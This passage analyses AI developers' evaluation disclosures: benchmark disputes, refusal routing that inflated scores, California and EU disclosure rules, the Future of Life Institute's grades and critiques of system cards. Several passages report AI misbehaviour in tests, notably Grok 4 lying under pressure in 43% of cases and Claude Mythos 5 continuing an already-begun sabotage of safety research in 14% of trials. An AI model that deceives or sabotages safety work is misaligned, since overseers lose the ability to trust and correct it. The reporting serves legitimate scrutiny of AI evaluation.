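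LMArena responded within days that Meta's reading of its rules did not match what LMArena expected of developers, and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena published about 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and tightened its policy. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and denied training on test questions.

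Meta had disclosed the variant, but only in small print. Under the FMTI's rule, the variant's rating would still count as a capability result, as did OpenAI's coding score from an unreleased version of o3.

OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 only to software developers at first, as Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1* on launch day. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that no separate system card would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Two days later, OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, and they did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

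OpenAI had a case on a literal reading of the White House agreement, since the promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. But it had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, a model with a published safety evaluation. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside the company could tell whether the improvement had made GPT-4.1 exceed the risk thresholds that GPT-4o had stayed under. A month later OpenAI opened a website with a selection of its safety results, including some for GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. These results came without the account of methods and outside testers that a system card usually gives.

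xAI presented Grok 4's benchmark results in a livestream, and Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, could find no written version from the company. A week after the launch, xAI still had not published a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

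xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. It was the company's first, according to ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Its seven pages of text contain some worrying figures. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% depending on the version, while human experts scored 22.1%. On a test of honesty under pressure, it lied in 43% of cases. xAI also cited "third-party testing" of the model's hacking skills without naming the tester.

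The card covers only the versions of Grok 4 that customers could use in August. By then, xAI had added safety instructions to the system prompt and changed the prompt after launch to correct bad behaviour. xAI wrote that the safety instructions greatly reduced harmful answers, but it published no results without them. The August version almost never answered harmful requests in xAI's tests, but the card gives no comparable results for the version that people had been using since July. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its cloud service, reports that its own tests found the model less aligned than the others it offers there.

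### What self-publication allows

On 24 November 2025, the day it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected what the model's system card said about training on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles with public training questions, public test questions and private questions. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training questions, but it had reshuffled the public questions and trained on material from both the training and test sets.

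The original card also contained a chart of scores on the public test questions. The model had trained on such questions, so a high score on them was weak evidence of reasoning. Anthropic replaced the chart with results that the ARC Prize Foundation had itself measured on the hidden questions. Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on those, and the correction doesn't affect that figure.

Anthropic listed the change at the front of the card, which is better practice than silently replacing the file. However, no outsider could have discovered the error in the text, because only Anthropic knew what it had trained on.

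The rest of the card contains the most detailed account of overlap between training data and benchmarks in any of these launch documents. Anthropic removed training documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, or that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one (a token is a word or part of a word). Some benchmark questions remained in the training data. On one problem from the AIME mathematics competition, the model reached the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but gave the problem's correct answer, 237. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably memorised the answer and warned that its AIME score of 92.77% might be inflated. Anthropic gave no overlap percentage for any benchmark, so this disclosure would earn no points under the 2025 FMTI rule.

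A developer that writes its own report can also choose which version of a test to include. Anthropic thought that the airline section of a customer-service benchmark contained mistakes, so it wrote a corrected version. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original, against 70% for the older Sonnet 4.5, and 87.8% on Anthropic's version, against 77.4%. The corrections may well be right, and Anthropic sent them to the benchmark's makers. It also published both sets of scores, though a less careful company could have published only the second.

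Anthropic's card reported two results for a test of financial analysis. Anthropic measured 61.07%, while the independent firm Vals AI measured 55.2% with the same settings. If Anthropic had left out the lower figure, readers could not have learned of the gap from the card.

The second case of late disclosure concerns the funding of a benchmark. The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support only that day, in a footnote to an updated version of its paper. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding before o3 was announced.

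OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and most had believed only Epoch AI would use them. Epoch AI admitted it should have pushed harder to be open. Its lead mathematician thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

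There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a reader of the December announcement would have taken FrontierMath for an independent test. The FMTI covers whether a developer pays its outside testers, but none of its nine evaluation indicators covers who paid for the benchmark or who has seen the answers.

### Longer cards, and reports on models nobody can buy

Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers more than 20 capability benchmarks, as well as refusals, honesty, resistance to attacks, signs of deception, the model's possible welfare, and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and labels those that outsiders ran. Most capability results are averages of five runs with stated settings, and a few have margins of error, such as 59.27% ± 1.34% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench. In December 2025 Anthropic added a link to further public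 details on its prompts, which partly supplies what the FMTI's scorers had found missing for Claude 4.

Google DeepMind keeps its model cards short, summarising its tests for severe dangers there and publishing the full results in separate safety reports. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more information than earlier cards on training data, distribution and intended uses, but not on evaluations. The company now publishes cards steadily, and its *Model cards* page listed updates into August 2026, including cards for small and specialised models.

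OpenAI's recent cards include cautions about test settings. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, OpenAI explains that it runs its safety tests without the finished product's additional safeguards. It also tests the latest versions of its older models for comparison, so their scores may differ from those it published at launch. Readers who combine numbers from successive cards in one table can therefore be comparing different versions of the same model.

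In 2026 Anthropic was also publishing risk reports, which are not tied to product launches. Its 186-page August report covers events up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says the report describes two unreleased models, one roughly equal to Anthropic's existing best models and the other somewhat better. The better one scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to use the better model only inside the company.

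A developer can take large risks with a model it never sells, for instance by letting it write code for its successor. A system card tied to a launch would never describe such a model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index wouldn't give credit for disclosing those risks either, because it scores one released flagship model per company. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to. Anthropic's report still had no outside check, because the trust that helps govern the company can request an external review but had not done so.

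### How refused questions changed a model's scores

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards that made independent testing unusually difficult. Separate software screened every prompt for subjects such as biology, cybersecurity and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Testers who used the API got a refusal for each flagged prompt, and could either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

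Their choices produced very different scores, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures | Only what Fable 5 answered itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

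The overall index barely changed, presumably because few of its tasks triggered the screening. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. That test has 198 questions, so if Vals AI used all of them, the lower score represents 110 correct answers and the higher one about 184. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the other 74 or so, which is about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score, published as Fable 5's.

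The three methods measure different things. Letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refuses measures what customers get, at least in Anthropic's own apps. Leaving out refused questions comes closer to measuring Fable 5 itself, but it changes the test, because the remaining questions contain less biology and may be easier or harder. Counting refusals as failures measures how useful Fable 5 is to a biologist with no fallback model, but it shows almost nothing about how much biology the model knows.

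Another firm, Artificial Analysis, published only blended scores, with Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which wanted to protect its hidden puzzles, did not run its verified tests. The same kind of outside check had made the corrected Opus 4.5 result credible. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI advertised that it never switches users to another model without telling them.

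Readers can now compare a model's scores with those of other models only if the launch document states how its tests treated refusals. None of the FMTI's nine evaluation indicators covers this.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Until 2025, all of these documents were voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

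These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

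Other information goes only to the state. The large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they report serious safety incidents to it. The act doesn't require developers to publish an account of their internal models, but Anthropic's risk report included one.

SB 53 would have weakened two of the excuses developers gave in 2025. Under the act, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. A preview open to the public would probably count as deployment. The act also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so OpenAI could no longer exempt a model like GPT-4.1 simply because it had better ones. It is unknown whether the act would have covered GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not disclosed how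 much computing power it used.

The European Union relies more on regulators. Duties for general-purpose models under its AI Act took effect on 2 August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code's transparency chapter leaves publication optional. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks developers to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report that includes evaluation results, the methods behind them and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Developers need to publish only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore receive most of what an outsider would need to judge a test, while the public sees a few paragraphs on the developer's website. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety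 and security chapter.

The effect of these rules is hard to separate from existing practice, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published cards for years. xAI changed the most. It published its first card 18 days after the European duties began and noted in it that the results covered versions available in the EU. The timing may be a coincidence, since models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The link with California is clearer. xAI (2025) updated its risk framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared that it complied with the act. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then assessed dangerous capabilities under that framework.

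Of the four layers of disclosure, SB 53 covers the results of risk tests and, loosely, who ran them. Neither SB 53 nor the public part of the European code requires developers to publish their prompts, number of attempts or train-test overlap, or any capability results beyond those relevant to severe risks. A company could comply fully with both and still score zero on all four FMTI indicators for reproducibility and overlap.

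## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The FMTI awards a point for publishing a test result even if the test was poor. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, instead asks a panel of experts to judge how responsibly companies behave. In the fourth edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance.

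The institute's staff collect the evidence from system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. The index's reviewers weigh this evidence as they see fit and give one grade per area, whereas the FMTI's scorers mark each item 0 or 1 under a written rule. Disclosure counts only as evidence of conduct, so a company can get a low grade for a poor test even if it documents the test carefully. A company that runs excellent tests in secret can also get a low grade, because the reviewers never see them. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

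### What the reviewers look at

Risk assessment is the area that covers the tests developers run or commission. It has six indicators:

| Indicator | What reviewers judge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether the developer tested for abilities such as weapon-making, hacking or deception before release | Methods and results in system cards |
| Elicitation | How clearly the developer explains its efforts to draw out the model's full ability | Tools, number of attempts, computing power, use of versions without safeguards |
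| Human uplift trials | Whether controlled trials compared people doing a harmful task with and without the model | Study designs and published findings |
| Independent review | Whether outside experts checked the developer's own tests and its reading of the results | Who the experts were, what they could see and what they published |
| Outside testing before release | Whether independent testers had meaningful access to the model | Testers' names, access, pay and freedom to publish, partly from the survey |
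| Bug bounties | Whether the developer rewards outsiders for finding ways to make the model misbehave | Programme rules and payments |

The elicitation indicator covers settings that the FMTI's nine evaluation indicators leave out. For 2026, the evidence includes OpenAI's rule for hacking challenges, which counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and the software that Meta's model could use in similar tests. For xAI, the institute found only that it had tested a model version without safeguards.

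There was almost nothing to grade on two indicators, independent review and uplift trials. Independent review is marked "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, and none had run an uplift trial on the model under review. Anthropic had run one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5's system card. Panoplia Laboratories had run an uplift trial on novices doing laboratory work, with models that included Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google compared people who talked to its newer model with a control group, but that study measured how far the model could sway them, not how much it would help an attacker.

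Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework, a narrower job than judging whether its tests were sound.

The grading scale combines the quality of the tests with the danger of the model. An A in risk assessment means comprehensive tests, strong independent review and "no serious harm potential", while an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled harm. If the scale is applied strictly, a developer with excellent tests of a dangerous model could not earn an A.

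### Four editions of grades

The first edition, in late 2024, covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Anthropic came first with an overall C and Meta failed, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The institute had added DeepSeek by July 2025 (Hardin, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, 2025). It added Alibaba Cloud in the winter edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and the French company Mistral in July 2026.

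The table gives the risk assessment grades from the two latest editions. The last column covers five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (when a model pursues hidden goals), and manipulation.

| Company and 2026 model | December 2025 | July 2026 | Dangers with reported tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | B | C+ | All five |
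| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | B | C+ | All except manipulation |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C+ | All five |
| Meta: Muse Spark | D | D+ | All except manipulation |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 | D | D- | All except AI research |
| Z.ai: GLM 5 | D+ | F | None |
| Alibaba Cloud: Qwen 3.5 Max | D | F | None |
| DeepSeek: V4 | D | F | None |
| Mistral: Large 3 | – | F | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported substantive tests, with methods, results and a conclusion about the level of risk. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having high capability in both biology and cyberattacks, and Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make or release a biological or chemical weapon. xAI published scores but assigned no risk level, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its assessment.

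Z.ai reported that GLM 5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding weaknesses in real software. But it presented the score as a sign of ability, and the institute did not count it as risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess danger.

The institute also had to take much of its evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro from a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, because Google's model card for 3.1 Pro refers readers to the older report. A company that updates its models every few months will probably reuse reports this way often. This saves work, but readers have to trust that the old test results still apply to the new model.

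Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+, and the published findings don't include a reason. The lack of an uplift trial can't explain Anthropic's fall, because the institute had already criticised the company for that in December. The reviewers may have become stricter. In December they gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud a D, although the institute was urging both to publish "basic model evaluations". On the 2026 scale, a D means fragmented assessments, so an F seems to better describe a company that publishes none.

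### What the survey adds to system cards

The survey covers subjects that system cards often leave out, such as the terms on which outsiders test a model, and the institute publishes the answers. OpenAI's answers are the most informative. Its card for GPT-5.5 includes findings from Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception. OpenAI told the institute that it agrees on or co-writes the published excerpts with the tester, "with OpenAI having the final say" over what goes into the card. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish anything from before the release, but not to publish tests they run on the released model.

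Google DeepMind also claims the final say over its model cards, and publishes only its own high-level summaries of testers' findings. This doesn't show that either company has suppressed a bad result. According to OpenAI, METR published its own account under these terms and wrote that OpenAI's redactions had not substantially changed its conclusions. But the outside findings in a system card are best treated as a selection that the developer approved.

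OpenAI disclosed that its outside testers finished only after its own staff were using the model widely. Meta's outside testers finished before its staff reached that level of use. The timing matters because a model that can hack or sabotage research could do damage inside the company before any customer sees it.

When asked about the version it tested, Google ticked the option that it had changed the model after the final safety tests and had described all the changes in its documentation. In its comment, however, Google said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro and that the card did not mention them. It argued that the fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro met the standard. The institute's evidence sheet for the reviewers repeats the ticked option without this qualification, so a reviewer who read only the sheet would have thought Google was more open than it was.

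The survey can also contain information scored as missing in another index. In the 2025 FMTI, OpenAI lost the point for outside testing of o3 because it had not disclosed terms or payments. But OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute, in answers about o3 for the summer 2025 edition, that testers needed its approval to publish results of pre-release testing and that it had paid some private consultants regardless of their findings. This was more than OpenAI submitted to the FMTI, though it might still have failed the FMTI's rule because OpenAI did not name the consultants.

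A multiple-choice survey is easy to answer carelessly, and the institute can't verify the answers. In the same edition, Zhipu ticked the box for having commissioned outside tests, then wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with testers it preferred not to name. It also said both that it would reproduce testers' reports without redactions and that it published them after possible redactions. The institute's winter edition praised the company for letting testers publish without censorship. By 2026, the company, now called Z.ai, said it had commissioned no outside tests.

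### A dispute over paying testers

In the 2026 survey, the institute asked companies about their testers' independence. OpenAI named three testers with no financial ties to it: METR and the American and British government institutes. It left Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio off that list, which implies that it pays them. Google DeepMind also pays its testers.

Both companies defended their arrangements. OpenAI wrote that neither it nor its testers regard free use of its models as a financial incentive. Google wrote that it checks testers' independence and that payment does not depend on their conclusions. The institute still concluded that payment from the developer limits independence.

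The institute is right that a firm hoping for more work has a reason to be tactful, but unpaid testers are scarce. METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. A rule against payment could leave models with fewer outside tests. The institute named OpenAI and Google in this criticism because they had disclosed the payments. Anthropic and Meta left the question blank, and the institute faulted companies only in general terms for disclosing too little, which gives companies a small incentive not to answer.

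### Companies that did not answer

OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu gave the published answers from summer 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in the winter, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented this as a win for transparency. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond. In 2026 Meta answered for the first time, but xAI stopped answering, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply.

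Anthropic answered only two of the seven questions on outside testing. It named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester and explained who may publish the results, but skipped the questions on payment, access and how long the testing lasted.

Not answering the survey can directly lower a company's grade for information sharing, because participation is one of the indicators in that area. xAI's grade there fell from C to D when it stopped answering, and Meta's rose from D- to D+ when it started. Other factors must have mattered too, since Z.ai answered both times and fell from C- to D.

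Answering the survey affects the risk assessment grade indirectly. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported in the survey for the December edition that it commissioned outside tests. In 2026 the reviewers had only the Grok 4.1 model card, which named no testers. xAI's grade fell from D to D-, but the reviewers also criticized its weak elicitation and lack of tests of AI research, so a completed survey would probably not have helped much. Meta's improvement is equally hard to attribute to the survey, because Meta both answered it and published a long safety report on Muse Spark.

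### The panel and the institute's own views

Five of the seven reviewers in 2026 are professors who work on machine learning or AI safety, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The other two are Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. One reviewer, David Krueger, was a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI. That gives him relevant experience, but also a past tie to an organisation whose work he is judging.

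Several reviewers have strong public views. On the page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". People with such views can still grade fairly, and qualified experts will usually have opinions about AI safety. But a panel with more skeptics of catastrophic risk might well have graded differently, at least on plans to control future AI.

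The institute also campaigns on AI safety. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards, The American Bazaar reported. The institute's two-page summary of the 2026 edition describes the index as a way of "creating reputational pressure", although Tegmark had said the first edition was not meant to shame anybody. Both statements can be true if the aim is to improve companies' conduct, but companies have reason to see the index as part of a campaign.

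One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement that the institute issued in October 2025, and it is the clearest overlap between the institute's measuring and its campaigning. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company can refuse to sign and still test its models well. Endorsing the statement and taking part in the survey both count toward the grade for information sharing. If reviewers weighted that area's ten indicators equally, these two would together make up a thirtieth of the overall grade. Neither affects the grade for risk assessment.

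Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was an early supporter of the institute. The grades show no sign of favouritism towards xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh in 2026 and received a failing overall grade.

### Whether others could repeat the grades

Outsiders can read the evidence sheets and survey answers that the panel used, which is more than many rankings offer. They still can't reproduce the grades, because no rule connects a given piece of evidence to a grade and reviewers choose how much each indicator counts. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and, unlike the FMTI's researchers, publishes no measure of how often reviewers agreed. It acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

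Not every reviewer grades every area, and in December 2025 the institute required only three grades per area. With three reviewers, one reviewer changing a B to a C lowers the average by a third of a point, about the difference between a C+ and a C. Two of the panel's eight members also left between editions, and Trager joined. A fall from B to C+ could therefore result from a change in reviewers as easily as from worse testing.

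OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, a change that may mean little. If three people graded each area, two of them could have caused the fall by each lowering one grade by a single step, such as from B to B-. The institute's text still lists OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place, while the scorecard lists it as C.

The 2026 edition has other slips. The institute writes that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside tests came before or after wide internal use, but its own evidence sheet includes Meta's answer. The published survey table repeats Google's comment about Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenAI's column. In one evidence sheet, Anthropic's score on the hacking test Cybench is the success rate over single attempts, measured in ten trials, while in another the test allows ten attempts and any success counts. Anyone regrading the companies would first have to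 check the sheets against the system cards.

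## Independent reviews of developers' evaluation reports

The Future of Life Institute's panel gives each company a single grade for all its risk assessments, which leaves little room to examine one test closely. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), one panel member warned that reasoning that links an evaluation to a risk "is usually absent". A few outsiders have looked for that reasoning in individual reports. They assess whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, which can't be determined by counting disclosures.

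### From a test result to a conclusion about safety

Zach Stein-Perlman has run two websites about AI companies' safety practices. For *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), he read the latest reports on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of his examples concern o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4, which the 2025 FMTI also scored.

To argue that a model is safe enough, a company has to report a test result, explain what result would have been dangerous, and show that the model falls short of it. Stein-Perlman found that companies usually gave the result and the conclusion but didn't explain what result would have been dangerous, so readers can't tell what would have changed the conclusion.

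Stein-Perlman's first example is OpenAI's report on o3, which gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said the first test was "reaching saturation", meaning that o3 scored too high for it to be of much further use. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stein-Perlman thought the results looked more like evidence of danger, and OpenAI did not explain why they weren't.

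He found similar gaps in the other reports:

| Developer and danger | Published result | Developer's conclusion | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | Its Deep Research agent solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges | Models do not "sufficiently succeed" at them | What share would be sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Model does not consistently get people past the key obstacles | How human experts score on the same tests |
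| Anthropic, biology | Sonnet 4's scores on various tests, many with "thresholds" | Sonnet 4 does not need the stronger protections | What the thresholds mean and which tests decide |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Opus 4 did "generally" better than an older model that had passed two of three network tests | No dangerous ability | How many Opus 4 passed |

Stein-Perlman found some conclusions plausible. Google DeepMind's hacking scores, for instance, seemed low enough to him to support the company's view, although it had not named a threshold. Meta and Amazon disclosed even less. Meta wrote that it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking dangers, and Amazon wrote that it had done some adversarial testing of its Nova models, but Stein-Perlman notes that neither published the results.

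OpenAI and Anthropic each earned FMTI points for publishing risk results and for describing their risk thresholds. None of the index's nine evaluation indicators covers how the results compare with the thresholds. A developer can therefore describe a dangerous capability, publish test scores, and get full credit without explaining how the scores relate to the description.

### Weak elicitation

Even a well-explained threshold is little use if the test underestimates the model's abilities. Stein-Perlman argued that this happens often, because companies withhold useful tools from the model or count a wrongly formatted answer as a failure when a real user would ask again.

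Anthropic scored one version of Claude Sonnet at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24 on some of the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. METR had already scored the older version at 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older version was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that there might be a good reason for this, but Anthropic had not given one.

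Stein-Perlman's example from Meta is more extreme. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that the model did not turn out to be dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests did not justify that conclusion.

He says he cherry-picked these examples because the companies disclose too little for a systematic comparison. They show that published scores can be far too low, but his broader claim that models are generally much more capable than reported rests mainly on his judgement.

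### One attempt or several

Google DeepMind had a single test of its model's ability to do AI research. According to Stein-Perlman, it first gave the model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72.

A rise of this size doesn't require many attempts. If the model had a 15% chance of passing each task on every independent attempt, its expected score with eight attempts would be 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%. This is only an illustration, since the tasks probably differ in difficulty and the real score may include partial credit.

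Stein-Perlman prefers to count several attempts because people who use a model for research can run it repeatedly and keep the best output. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts for a similar reason, expecting that a model that passes a task 10% of the time could easily be improved to pass it much more often. But it later gave its models one attempt at AI research tasks, as OpenAI did.

Allowing several attempts makes most sense when someone can easily check which output is best, for example by measuring which program runs fastest. A single attempt may be more realistic for a break-in that would alert the victim if it failed. The choice matters most when a company compares the score with a threshold. If Google DeepMind had set its threshold at a hypothetical 0.5, the model would have scored well below it with one attempt and well above it with several. A threshold is therefore incomplete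 unless the company also sets the number of attempts.

### Replies and a scorecard

In the discussion under his essay, Stein-Perlman conceded that dangerous-capability tests might not matter much, since he did not expect the results to greatly affect companies' decisions. One commenter replied that this seemed circular and asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation.

Another commenter defended the high thresholds, arguing that a model could beat experts on current tests and still be of limited help to an attacker. The tests are short and, unlike real projects, don't require a model to remember much or keep learning. This is a plausible reason for not treating expert-level scores as proof of danger, but it doesn't excuse the missing explanation, because a company that reasons this way could say so in a paragraph. The commenter also thought Anthropic should have been more open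 about its reasoning.

None of the commenters spoke for a company. But Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that by late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. There is no sign that his criticism caused this change, and the change doesn't settle whether he was right about o3.

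Stein-Perlman also graded seven companies on his website AI Lab Watch, which has been inactive since September 2025. For risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities, he gave Anthropic 44%, OpenAI 34%, Google DeepMind 29%, Meta and xAI 6% each, Microsoft 1% and DeepSeek 0%. In a separate category for sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, the reverse of their order in risk assessment. The scores reflect the priorities of one person, who states on the site that he worries about future AI causing an existential catastrophe. He did not grade IBM, which leads the 2025 FMTI.

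### Bad results deep in a long system card

In 2026, a team led by Michael Riegler at the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, analysed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent the card is, how far outsiders can verify it, and how Anthropic reports good and bad news. The team read four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google for comparison, but did not test the models.

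Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers can't use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also points out that independent testers could not measure Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic released it only to selected partners. Simula added that OpenAI and Google have similar practices, and that Anthropic disclosed more than either about contamination and how its models compared with competitors'.

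On contamination, however, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details that its earlier cards included. An index that scores each card separately would probably miss this. Anthropic's partial disclosures had not earned the FMTI's point on train-test overlap, so dropping some of them would not lower its score. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar omission by comparing reports. Anthropic wrote for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one biology benchmark was no longer hard enough to rule out danger, but for Claude 4 it reported that the models were below the threshold on that benchmark without repeating the warning.

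Simula's most serious criticism was that, under a reassuring headline, Anthropic had quietly reported results that were worse than those of earlier models. Its main example came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5 before release. In Simula's summary, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

The test behind that figure was narrower than the summary suggests. The institute gave each model a record of work in which an AI research assistant had already begun to sabotage a safety project, and observed whether the model carried on. The full results are in the card that Anthropic published:

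| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% |

Mythos 5 never began such sabotage on its own in the institute's tests. The institute called the increase noteworthy but was uncertain what it meant for ordinary use, where a model may never face such a record. Simula's "seven times" is correct only when Mythos 5 is compared with Mythos Preview, and only for sabotage already under way. Simula's summary left out both conditions, so it exaggerated the result to anyone who read nothing else.

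Simula's criticism of the presentation was still reasonable. The figures are on page 130 of the card but not in the executive summary, where Anthropic described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. One of Simula's other examples is weaker, because Anthropic did mention in the executive summary that the model had become worse at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm.

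The remaining example, resistance to hidden malicious instructions, is mixed. In the executive summary, Anthropic highlighted its best result yet on one outside benchmark. It also wrote that Mythos 5 came between its two predecessors on tests of coding and computer use, meaning it did worse than one of them, but a reader could easily remember only the best result.

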